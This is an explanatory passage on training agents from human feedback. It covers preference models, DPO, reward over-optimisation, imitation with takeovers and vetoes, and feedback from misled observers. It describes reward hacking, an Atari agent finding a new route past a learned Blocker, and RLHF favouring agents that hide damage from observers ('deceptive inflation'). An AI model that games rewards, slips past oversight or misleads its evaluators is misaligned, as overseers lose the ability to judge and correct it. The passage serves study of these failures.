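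The labellers agreed on about 73% of comparisons. If every comparison had one right answer and people erred independently, each labeller would be right about 84% of the time. Some of the disagreement may instead reflect differences in what people want from an answer. The reward model predicted 72% of the choices made by labellers whose data it was trained on, and 70% of those made by other labellers. It therefore predicted a labeller's choices about as well as another labeller would, and more training on the same kind of data probably could not improve its predictions much.

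Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can keep repeating the last two steps with new comparisons. But most of the team's own comparisons were between answers the model gave before any reinforcement learning, so people saw relatively little of how training with the reward model changed its answers.

### Doing without the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets from comparisons to a policy without a separate reward model. It starts from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution, which *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out:

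$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The starting model gives the first a probability of 90% and the second 10%, and their rewards are 0 and 1, respectively. With $\beta$ at 1, the better answer's probability rises to 23%. With $\beta$ at 0.25, the penalty is weaker and the probability rises to 86%.

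For real prompts nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the equation also works backwards, from a policy to the reward for which that policy is best:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, this leaves a loss that contains only the policy and the starting model. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, it is

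$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

In the example with $\beta$ at 0.25, the probability of the better answer rose from 10% to 86%, and that of the worse one fell from 90% to 14%. The logarithms of the new-to-old probability ratios are 2.15 and -1.85, which differ by 4, so $\Delta$ is $0.25 \times 4 = 1$. This is exactly the gap between the rewards, so the policy itself now serves as the reward model.

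*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method and reports that it matched or outperformed existing forms of RLHF with almost no tuning. The method is also much simpler, since the developer just fits a model to a set of comparisons. In this basic form, though, the agent never tries anything out during training, so people can't respond to what it has learned unless the developer shows them the new model's answers.

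### Do people really compare totals?

The Bradley-Terry formula needs some quantity for people to compare. Christiano and most later researchers assumed that it was the summed reward within each clip. Knox and colleagues, who include both designers of TAMER, argue that people look at the quality of the decisions instead. They measure this by regret, the amount by which each move falls short of the best available one:

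$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \bigl[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \bigr]$$

The starred values are calculated assuming the best possible play from then on. In the regret account, people are more likely to prefer the clip with less regret, and the same formula as before gives the probability.

Suppose the cleaning robot gets a reward of -1 for every move, and it is six moves from the exit with nothing left to clean. In one clip it takes two steps towards the exit, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips total -2, so the summed-reward account gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The steps towards the exit have no regret. Each step away has a regret of 2, one for the step and one for the step back, so that clip has a total regret of 4. The regret account therefore gives the clip of the robot heading for the exit a 98% chance of being preferred, which seems closer to how people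 would choose.

The two accounts can also predict opposite choices. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one car is speeding towards a brick wall and another has just escaped a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher total reward when the clip ends because it hasn't lost anything yet, but most people would still pick the second.

To test the accounts on real choices, Knox and colleagues taught online workers the rules of a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid. They collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average loss was 0.69 for a coin toss, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. People's actual choices had a probability of roughly 57% under the regret account and 54% under summed reward. Regret was the better predictor, but both accounts predicted individual choices poorly.

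Regret had a clearer advantage when data was scarce. With about 20 to 90 comparisons, it led to near-optimal policies more often than the summed-reward account did. With about 180 or more, both accounts always led to near-optimal policies. However, the researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward account. Without those comparisons, it did worse than random moves.

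If people judge by regret but a developer fits summed reward, the learned "reward" measures how good each move is compared with the best one. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the consequences of this mistake. If the learned values were exact, it would do little harm, because the best moves would score 0 and all others less. But comparisons between clips of equal length can't show whether every move's score is a few points too high. If it is, an agent could score more by wandering about than by ending the episode.

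This matters less for chatbots, as long as each answer counts as a single step. It could matter again for language models that work through long tasks.

### How the question changes the answer

Developers could also keep the formula and get people to state preferences that fit it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of doing this with the delivery game.

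In the first experiment, people saw each clip's summed reward or its regret displayed beside the clip. Their choices shifted significantly towards whichever measure they saw, although nobody told them to use it. This is the firmest of the results because each group had about 40 people, but a developer would already need to have the reward to compute those numbers.

Next, they taught people to calculate either summed reward or regret themselves, with ten people per group. This also worked within the same game. When people then judged clips from a new game about a spaceship, those who had learned to add up rewards still did so, but the judgments of those who had learned to calculate regret matched regret no better than an untrained group's. The researchers suspect fatigue, as the regret group reported more trouble concentrating. Untrained people's judgments were also already fairly close to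 regret, which left less room for improvement. Closer agreement with a formula did not guarantee better policies either. In the original game, when the researchers fitted summed reward to both groups' answers, those from people trained to add up rewards produced worse policies than those from an untrained group.

Finally, the researchers changed only the question, with nine people per group. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers slightly but significantly towards summed reward. Asking which path showed better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random teleports, a question meant to draw attention to the van's final position moved answers towards regret instead. The size of these effects is uncertain because the groups were so small. Still, everyone had learned the same rewards, so people's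 comparisons depend at least partly on how the question is worded.

The buttons matter as well. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, had 360 people steer a program towards a better news summary or better colours in a photo. They wrote the paper in 2022 and released it in 2026. The program used Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings in few tries, instead of reinforcement learning, but it faced the same problem of learning from people's opinions. Each person used one of six interfaces:

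- a slider to rate one result
- a choice between two results, with ties allowed
- a slider for each of several results
- a ranking of several results without ties
- a ranking with ties
- a ranking with ties on a labelled scale from "terrible" to "excellent", so that people could also show how far apart the results were

All six had an "I don't know" option.

People who rated one result at a time needed more rounds than people who chose between two. Choosing between two took less time per round than ranking several, but not significantly less per result. In both tasks, people who had to rank without ties said "I don't know" more often than those who used the labelled scale. Some of them may have thought the results were equally good but had no way to record a tie. An interface that allowed neither ties nor "I don't know" would record that indifference as a preference, and the reward model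 would be trained to fit it.

Ou and colleagues recommend the ranking on a labelled scale. Their results support this for photos, where it produced higher ratings and higher estimates of user satisfaction than the alternatives. The case is weak for text, where the scale did no better than the other two rankings on the program's estimate of what people liked, and the reported statistics favour the simple choice between two options. The study also had no correct answers to check against, so it can't show which interface captured people's views most accurately.

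The study also gives some idea of how much raw data of this kind is usable. The researchers kept 360 of the 635 participants after checks that included a minimum reading time of three seconds per round for text. Even careful answers may mislead if people can't see everything that matters. Some systems infer preferences from when a person takes over the controls instead of asking.

### When the score rises and the quality falls

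A reward model is only an estimate, and training pushes the agent towards whatever behaviour the model scores highest. Good behaviour can earn a high score, but so can behaviour that the model misjudges. Early in training, higher scores mostly reflect better behaviour. Later, the agent increasingly exploits the model's mistakes, and its score can keep rising while its behaviour gets worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

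Reward model overoptimization is hard to measure with people, because someone would have to judge the agent at every stage. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. The researchers trained other reward models on its judgements, then trained agents against those models while tracking the gold score. According to *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the gold score first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then levelled off or fell.

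Removing the reward model does not remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. If $d$ is the square root of the divergence, quality followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

which climbs until $\log d = a/b - 1$ and then drops. Some models relied too much on simple features, such as the length of an answer. A correction for length did not cure the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

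How far a model can safely drift depends on how many comparisons stand behind it. Aouad and colleagues proved a limit for a simplified case in which the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

$K$ is the allowed divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. With few comparisons, allowing more divergence gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. More comparisons raise the limit, but very slowly. If the gain grows as $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40%.

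They then tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and much smaller reward models. For each reward model, they generated up to 8,192 answers to a prompt, kept the one with the highest score, and looked for the number of answers at which the gold score peaked. For the smallest reward model, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, a plain logarithm 99.0%, and a straight line 57%. Diminishing returns are therefore clear, but there is little evidence for the exact formula at that size. The evidence for it was stronger with larger reward models when the labels had no noise. The results might differ with human judgements, and all the comparisons were between answers from the starting model.

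The drift penalty keeps the agent close to behaviour that people have already judged. Another remedy is to collect fresh comparisons during training, so that people judge the agent's new behaviour too. Christiano and colleagues tested what happens without fresh comparisons, using a program as the judge. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, some agents that played Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. Early clips, in which the agent plays badly, show many missed balls and few winning shots, so the reward model had probably learned that losing points was bad but not that scoring was good. Anyone who watched one of those rallies could have corrected this by preferring a clip in which the agent scored.

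People have to keep checking the agent's behaviour, which is slow and expensive. Developers can instead use another AI model to compare answers, or an automatic check where one exists, such as running code to see whether it works. In the experiments by Aouad and colleagues, an AI model made all 300,000 comparisons. It is unclear how much of the training of current commercial models still relies on human comparisons, because developers rarely publish the proportions. An AI judge can compare answers as fast as the agent produces them, but if it was trained on people's comparisons, it may have the same gaps.

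## Demonstrations, takeovers and vetoes

A robot that learns from approval or comparisons gets feedback on how well it did, but has to discover better behaviour by itself. Someone who can do the task can help more directly, with demonstrations, takeovers or vetoes.

### Why copying is not enough

The simplest way to use a recorded demonstration is to copy it, which researchers call behavioural cloning. A program trains a policy on the recorded situations and actions to predict what the person would do in each situation. This method needs no reward and no trial and error.

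One mistake can lead to others. Suppose the demonstrator always drove the cleaning robot down the middle of the room. The robot copies nearly every move correctly, but turns one cell too early and ends up in a corner. The demonstrator never went there, so the recordings don't show how to get out. The robot's next move is little better than a guess, and it may take the robot even farther from the demonstrated path.

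Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how fast such mistakes can add up. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the robot picks a wrong action in a situation the demonstrator visited, and $T$ the number of steps in the task. If mistakes had no consequences, the robot would make $\epsilon T$ of them on average. But an early mistake can spoil every step after it, so the guarantee is much weaker:

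$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

$J$ is the expected total cost of a run, with each step costing between 0 and 1, and $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator's policy. If $\epsilon$ is 1% and a run has 50 steps, $\epsilon T$ is half a mistake and $T^2\epsilon$ is 25. This is a worst case, but in some tasks the cost does grow with the square of the run's length.

Copying can fail badly in practice too. In a driving simulator, *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* tested a policy trained to copy 20,000 steps of human driving. On new roads it never reached its destination and covered 16% of the route on average, while the human driver succeeded 95% of the time. The unfamiliar roads and the build-up of mistakes probably both contributed.

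The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing examples:

1. An expert demonstrates the task, and the program fits a policy to the recording.
2. The robot runs this policy, and the expert gives the right action for every situation it reaches.
3. The program adds these answers to all the earlier data and fits a new policy to the whole collection.
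4. The robot runs the new policy, and the cycle repeats.

When the robot strays into the corner, the expert's answer is "go left", and the next policy has an example to follow. If the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task, at least one of the policies satisfies

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\epsilon_N + \text{a constant}$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest average error any single policy could have achieved across all the rounds, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover within a couple of steps, $u$ is about 2 and the cost grows only in proportion to $T$. If a mistake can't be undone, such as driving down a staircase, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage over copying disappears.

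DAgger requires the expert to say what they would do while the robot does something else. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that this makes training less safe and probably makes people's answers worse, because the car they are trying to steer seems slow to respond. In their human-gated version, the person watches, takes full control when they think it necessary, and then hands it back. The policy learns to copy what the person did while in control. In simulated and real driving tests, this worked better than DAgger or behavioral cloning.

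### Takeovers on a real robot

A robot that only imitates its operator's corrections also picks up the operator's hesitations and detours. With a reward, it can find out which corrections actually help. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, built a system called HIL-SERL, in which robot arms learn by trial and error while an operator stands by. Training for one task goes as follows:

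1. The operator steers the arm to collect about 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished one, which takes around five minutes. A classifier learns to tell them apart from camera images. From then on it supplies the reward, 1 for success and 0 otherwise.
2. The operator demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times, and the program saves the recordings in a demonstration store.
3. The arm attempts the task under its own policy, and the program saves these attempts in a second store.
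4. When the arm gets stuck or heads for trouble, the operator takes over with a 3D mouse. The program saves the operator's moves in both stores.
5. Throughout the attempts, the program updates the policy using batches of data drawn half from each store, and regularly sends the new version to the arm.

Drawing half of each batch from the demonstration store keeps the robot learning from a few minutes of human control, even after hours of its own attempts.

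The updates are off-policy, meaning that the program can learn from moves the current policy would not have made, including the operator's. A neural network estimates the value $Q$, and training shrinks the square of

$$Q(s,a) - \bigl[\,r + \gamma\,Q(s',a')\,\bigr]$$

This is the cleaning robot's temporal-difference error with the sign reversed. The action $a'$ is also now the one the current policy would take in the next state $s'$, instead of the one with the highest entry in a table. The policy then shifts towards actions with a high $Q$, even if the operator never chose them.

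The trained arms succeeded in all 100 test trials on each of twelve tasks. The table compares them with arms that only imitated people. For ten of the tasks, the imitating arms learned through human-gated DAgger, with the same number of attempts and a similar number of takeovers. For the other two, where takeovers are impractical, they copied 50 demonstrations of Jenga and 200 of flipping.

| Task | HIL-SERL training (hours) | Success of imitation | Seconds per attempt, imitation | Seconds per attempt, HIL-SERL |
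|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Fit a solid-state drive | 1 | 79% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Pick up and plug in a USB cable | 2.5 | 26% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Clip a cable in place | 1.25 | 95% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Shelf, first side panel | 2 | 77% | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| Shelf, second side panel | 1.75 | 79% | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Shelf, top panel | 1 | 35% | 8.9 | 2.4 |
| Fit a car dashboard part | 2 | 41% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
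| Pass an object between two arms | 2.5 | 79% | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Fit a timing belt | 6 | 2% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% | – | – |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 | 46% | 3.9 | 3.8 |

The arms became faster than the imitators because the discount rewards them for cutting out wasted movement, which an imitator would reproduce.

The effect of the takeovers varied by task. With 200 demonstrations but no takeovers, success was 48% for the memory card, zero for the dashboard and 100% for flipping. With neither demonstrations nor takeovers, it was zero for all three. Takeovers were long at first, then became shorter and rarer until the operator no longer had to step in, perhaps partly because the operator had learned which corrections helped.

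Other teams have had mixed results with HIL-SERL. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured an average success rate of 84% on five tasks in *UniIntervene++*. *OHP-RL* reports 98%, 36% and 16% on three tasks, and Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) got between 0% and 17% on five tasks in *ReF-HIL*. Each team was also testing its own rival system, and the tasks, operators and training times differed, so it is hard to say which figures are typical. These newer systems keep much of HIL-SERL's design but try to learn more from each takeover or to manage with fewer of them.

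### What a takeover means

When a person takes control from an agent near a vase, the program can record the person's actions. It can also learn from the fact that the person intervened. HIL-SERL uses only the actions, which it adds to the agent's experience, and otherwise relies on the reward.

Human-gated DAgger trains the robot to copy the person's actions during a takeover. This works well if those actions are good, but the method doesn't use what the robot was doing just before the takeover.

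A takeover can also signal that the robot was doing something bad. Lin and colleagues describe an earlier method, RLIF, that gives the robot a negative reward when the person steps in. The person doesn't have to control the robot especially well afterwards, because it learns mainly to avoid situations that lead people to take over.

*OHP-RL* combines these two meanings. At each takeover the program saves the person's action $a_p$ and the action $a_w$ that the robot had proposed. It then treats the pair as a preference and adds a term to the robot's training that rewards it for choosing an action $a$ close to the person's and far from the rejected one. Training reduces

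$$\beta(s)\,\bigl(\lVert a - a_p\rVert - \lVert a - a_w\rVert\bigr)$$

The weight $\beta(s)$ depends on how much better the person's action still looks than the robot's current choice:

$$\beta(s) \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-[Q(s,a_p)-Q(s,a)]}}$$

If the person takes the detour round the vase (worth 0.77) and the robot would still drive through the vase (worth -0.09), the weight is 0.70. The weight drops to 0.5 once the robot's choice is just as good, and it drops further if the robot finds something better. Where nobody took over, training pushes the weight towards zero.

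A robot arm trained this way pressed a bell in every test, pushed a ball to its target 70% of the time and moved a sandbag 68% of the time. With a fixed weight of 0.5, success on the bell fell to 76%. In the most informative test, the operator only moved the arm out of danger instead of guiding it towards the goal. Success on the sandbag fell from 68% to 52%, compared with a fall from 66% to 30% for SiLRI, a competing method that relies more on imitation. Moving the arm to safety is a poor example of how to move a sandbag, but it still shows that the rejected action was worse.

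A third possible meaning of a takeover is that failure was coming. People often step in before anything has gone wrong, so their corrections cover fairly safe situations and teach the robot nothing about the dangerous ones ahead. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* addresses this by simulating the next ten steps, or one second, assuming the agent repeats its current action. The person sees the predicted path on a screen and takes over if it ends in a crash. The program then records that the person's action was better than the agent's, both in the current situation and in the next few predicted ones. The agent learns from these pairs of actions through a version of the comparison formula used for reward models, and also copies the person's actions.

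If someone turns the cleaning robot left when it is three cells from a vase, the program also records "left is better than straight on" for the cells closer to the vase, which the robot never had to enter. The same correction may be wrong further along, where turning left might send the robot into a wall.

This method reached a 76% success rate in the driving simulator after a real person supervised it for 10,000 steps, which took 12 minutes. The person drove for 29% of those steps. The best alternative reached 46%, with the person driving 49% of the time. In further tests with a program as the supervisor, the full method reached 81%, compared with 42% for imitation alone and 4% for the preferences alone, so the agent needed both. Extending each correction over four predicted steps worked best. With more steps, success eventually fell, as the theory predicts. All the tests were in simulation,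 and the method assumes that the person always knows the best correction.

### When a rescue rewards the mistake

Rescues can also teach the wrong lesson. Suppose the cleaning robot moves one cell towards a vase instead of taking the six-move detour. A person takes over, backs it out and drives it round the detour, which takes seven more moves. The +1 arrives on the eighth move, so the recorded return for the robot's mistake is

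$$0.95^7 \approx 0.70$$

That is close to the detour's 0.77, so in the recordings the mistake looks almost as good as the right move. Without the rescue, the robot would have smashed the vase and got -0.09.

The figure of 0.70 is correct for a robot that always has a rescuer or has learned to back out by itself, but it is too high for this robot on its own. How much of the false credit reaches the mistake depends on the learning rule. A method that trains on recorded returns gives the mistake all of it. HIL-SERL instead uses what the robot's own policy would do next, which helps if $Q$ is accurate. But the person always steps in before the crash, so the robot may never experience one and $Q$ may not reflect how bad it is. In the HIL-SERL paper, Luo and colleagues warn operators not to keep driving the arm all the way to success, because this inflates the values and can make training unstable,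 especially early on.

One repair is to charge the robot for needing help, as RLIF does. A penalty of 1 on the move towards the vase would lower its return from 0.70 to -0.30. ReF-HIL instead corrects how the robot's moves rank against a person's. The program first learns a separate reference from successful human driving. This gives a sensible action $a_{\text{ref}}$ for each situation and an estimate of its value. For up to ten of the robot's moves before each takeover, training then reduces

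$$\max\bigl(0,\; c + Q(s,a_{\text{before}}) - Q(s,a_{\text{ref}})\bigr)$$

The expression is zero only if the robot's move is worth at least a margin $c$ less than the reference action. If the reference is the detour, worth 0.77, and the margin is 0.1, the value of the move towards the vase must fall from 0.70 to 0.67 or below. That is still far above the true value of -0.09, but to choose the detour, the robot only needs to value it more than the move towards the vase.

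ReF-HIL adds three further parts:

- A penalty applies whenever the main network values the reference action below the separate estimate. This stops the values of good actions from sinking too low.
- The operator can mark a situation as beyond recovery. The program then gives it the value of paying the cost of a step over and over without ever succeeding.
- A "fence" surrounds the kinds of action that people have taken in each situation. Inside it, the robot can look for better actions with no penalty for differing from the person. Outside it, the value drops as the action gets further from the reference.

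With 20 demonstrations per task, a robot arm trained this way reached 90% success in 18 to 63 minutes on five tasks, including unscrewing a cap and routing two cables. Its final success rates were between 92% and 100%, compared with 5% to 87% for human-gated DAgger. Without the value corrections, success on the cable task fell from 95% to 47%. Removing the fence lowered success on that task by 18 points, but the robot did slightly better without it on a gear assembly task.

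These results show that the corrections help, but not that false credit from rescues was the main problem, because the test removed the penalty on earlier moves and the support for good actions together. Luo and colleagues examined the values along one successful cable run and found that, without the corrections, the network's values for the early moves were far too low. Early in training, its average error was 0.65, compared with 0.14 with the corrections. The reward came at the end of a long task and had not yet spread back to the early moves, so on this run the human reference probably helped most by showing that those moves led toward success.

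The ReF-HIL paper also describes two other methods from 2026. Max-Q trains on recorded returns, which quickly passes credit for a success back to earlier steps but also credits mistakes that a person had to correct. PACT uses successful demonstrations to find stretches where the robot did worse than a person would have, and lowers the values of those stretches.

### Clumsy and inconsistent corrections

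So far we have assumed that the person takes over smoothly. That is reasonable for a single arm controlled with a 3D mouse, but not for a humanoid robot, whose operator controls a whole body and two hands through motion capture. The operator's pose rarely matches the robot's exactly at takeover, so even skilled operators hesitate, pull the hand back or fumble before they make progress.

*ROVE* treats the operator's early fumbling as a separate stage of the takeover. It gives each ordinary step a reward of -1 and applies a penalty of 500 when the operator starts to make real progress. If the task then takes another 30 steps, the return is about -30 just after that point and about -530 just before it. This lower return keeps the robot's mistake and the operator's fumbling from getting credit for the eventual success.

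The value estimates also lean towards the better outcomes. Suppose one recovery from a position took 20 steps and another took 60. An ordinary average gives -40, which understates the position's value for a robot that could learn the quicker recovery. Giving results above the estimate a weight of 0.9 and results below it a weight of 0.1 raises the estimate to -24. The program then labels the 30% of actions with the highest advantage as good and trains the robot to produce similar actions.

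Over three rounds of attempts and takeovers, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% at wiping a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at putting bread in a toaster. Human-gated DAgger, which copied every correction, did worse on both tasks than learning from demonstrations alone, and its robot often moved hesitantly. When a variant of ROVE moved the penalty to the start of the takeover, success on the whiteboard fell from 65% to 50%. The difference was only three trials out of 20, so it is weak evidence that the exact timing matters.

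Corrections can also be precise in some ways and careless in others. Someone guiding a plug into a socket may correct one joint of the arm the same way every time, while another joint ends up wherever is convenient. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, found that the spread of people's corrections differed about threefold between the joints of an arm. Their system starts with a large pretrained model that proposes movements from camera images and a written instruction. A second model predicts how a person would correct each proposal, giving an expected action $\hat a_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each of the $D$ numbers that make up the action. Training then limits how far the robot's action $a$ can stray from the expected one, measured by

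$$\rho = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{(a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

The formula divides by the square of the spread, so a deviation in the most consistent joint counts about nine times as much as an equal deviation in the least consistent one. The robot therefore stays close to the human demonstrations where they are consistent and can experiment elsewhere.

BEE averaged 91.2% success on three real tasks and one simulated one, compared with 57.5% for RLT, another method that uses takeovers, and 42.1% for DSRL, which cannot use them. On two of the tasks, the score covers only the final, delicate phase, and on one of those the pretrained model already succeeded 90% of the time. The clearest gain was in hanging up a bag of snacks, where success on the full task rose from zero to 85%. The method assumes that consistent corrections are good ones, so if an operator always makes the same error,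 the robot will have to stay close to that error.

### Letting a program decide when to help

Even with better learning rules, somebody has to watch the robot and decide when to step in. UniIntervene++ uses a second learning agent to make most of these decisions. At each decision point, this agent can leave the robot's own policy in control, steer the arm back towards a successful demonstration, or run a program that does the task from a set of basic movements. It is also trained by reinforcement learning. It receives the task reward minus a penalty for each use of help, so it earns more by handing back control as the robot improves.

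An assistant like this could come to rely on the helpers and never learn that the robot no longer needs them. The system therefore reserves periods in which the robot must act alone. These periods get longer if the robot keeps up with the demonstration and shorter if it strays or becomes unsafe.

Across five tasks, the trained robots succeeded 89.7% of the time, and a person controlled 0.77% of the training steps, compared with 54% under HIL-SERL. Liu's system, which aims to replace the operator with one demonstration, needed a person for 14% of the steps and succeeded 73.7% of the time. On a ring-moving task, the share of time under the robot's own policy grew from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from zero to 88%.

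People and programs together still controlled 56% of the training steps, about as many as the person alone controlled with HIL-SERL. Without the prepared program of basic movements, success fell to zero on both tasks where Lin and colleagues checked this, so the approach depends on having a program that can already do much of the job. A person also has to stay available for emergencies, and the 0.77% doesn't include time spent watching.

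### Vetoes

Takeovers allow some mistakes, as long as the person can repair them. When even one mistake is too many, the person has to block the action before it takes effect. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested in *Trial without Error* whether an agent could learn this way without ever causing a catastrophe, which they defined as anything the overseer considers unacceptable even at the start of training.

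The overseer sees the current state and the action the agent proposes. If the action would be catastrophic, the overseer substitutes a safe one, and the agent is penalised for the action it proposed. A robot is therefore penalised for a vetoed move towards a vase, even though the vase doesn't break.

Nobody can watch an agent for millions of steps, so the program also records every decision to block or allow. A neural network, the Blocker, learns to imitate those decisions and then permanently replaces the person. The researchers set it to block when its prediction is uncertain, because a needless veto does little harm compared with the disaster a missed one could cause.

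They tried this on three Atari games, with two of the authors as overseers for about four and a half hours per game. A catastrophe meant that the agent moved the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shot its own barriers in Space Invaders, or lost a life on the first level in Road Runner. In all three games, the overseer could prevent the catastrophe at the last moment and didn't need to be good at the game.

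Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents supervised by the overseer and then the Blocker caused none in Pong or Space Invaders, and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker even stopped an agent that had been trained to seek the forbidden zone.

In Road Runner, an early version of the Blocker failed. The agent could score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level than by struggling through the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another, which was to run along the top of the screen to the corner and wait there for the Coyote. The Blocker had probably seen too few similar examples. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the overseer's labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The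 rate without oversight was 0.005, so the final Blocker prevented about 98% of the deaths.

Large penalties without a veto did not completely stop agents from causing catastrophes either. In Pong, even an agent that had mastered the game still tried to enter the forbidden zone about once every hundred episodes. When the researchers switched off learning, the attempts became rarer or stopped, which suggests that the agent kept forgetting how bad the zone was as it learned other things. The Blocker therefore has to stay in place as long as the agent is learning.

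The main obstacle is the overseer's time. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs for each step, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples, and $\rho$ here is the number of steps per attempt. For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. The total is small because a beginner attempts catastrophes all the time. An agent that already avoids them attempts one in about 100,000 steps, and the same 120 examples would take about 110 days. In Montezuma's Revenge, where agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach all the dangerous ledges, the estimate is at least a year.

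The better an agent behaves, the longer it takes to train its Blocker. Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early, while a person is there to stop them, or calling the person only when the agent nears an unfamiliar or dangerous situation. The second option saves the most time in games with long safe stretches, but the program that decides when to call must never miss a new kind of danger.

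## When the person giving feedback is mistaken or misled

Demonstrations, takeovers and vetoes help only if the person knows better than the agent. A person's feedback can be wrong for four reasons:

- The person slips, for example by pressing "bad" instead of "good".
- The person sees only part of what happened, so a vase can break off camera.
- The person sees everything but has a false belief about how the environment works. Someone who thinks a dry floor is slippery may punish a safe shortcut.
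- Training has made the agent's behaviour persuasive, and the person approves of work that is wrong.

### A vase breaks off camera

Suppose a camera covers only part of the cleaning robot's room. In run A, the robot cleans both patches and leaves, but smashes a vase where the camera can't see. Without discounting, the true return is 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 - 1 = 1. The observer doesn't know about the vase and thinks it is 2. In run B, the robot cleans one patch, breaks nothing and leaves, for a return of 1.5. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the observer prefers A with probability

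$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(2-1.5)}} \approx 0.62$$

Someone who could see the whole room would prefer A only 38% of the time. But a reward model fitted to the observer's choices will score A half a point above B, so a robot that can only choose between A and B will learn to break the vase.

Even a fairly wary observer can make this mistake. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that a vase broke off camera would value A at 1.7 and still prefer it to B. They would switch to B only if they thought the chance was above 50%.

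Too much suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose that in another run, C, the robot cleans both patches without breaking anything, for a true return of 2. On camera, C looks exactly like A. An observer who puts the chance of hidden breakage at 80% values both runs at 1.2 and prefers B. The robot then learns to leave dirty a patch that it could have cleaned safely.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, proved that these two kinds of failure cover every case of a certain type. Let $G$ be the true return of a run and $G_{\text{obs}}$ the return that the observer expects from what they see. The observer's overestimate and underestimate are

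$$E^+ = \max(0,\ G_{\text{obs}} - G), \qquad E^- = \max(0,\ G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

The trusting observer overestimates run A by 1, and the suspicious one underestimates run C by 0.8. Lang and colleagues compare the policy that RLHF favours with a policy that is truly best:

- In *deceptive inflation*, the favoured policy looks better than the best one, and the observer overestimates it more on average.
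- In *overjustification*, the favoured policy is worse than the best one, and the observer underestimates it less on average. The agent gives up real return to make a better impression.

The theorem assumes that the person giving feedback makes unlimited comparisons and that the same events always look the same to them. Under these assumptions, if RLHF favours a policy that is not truly best over one that is, the favoured policy must show at least one of these failures.

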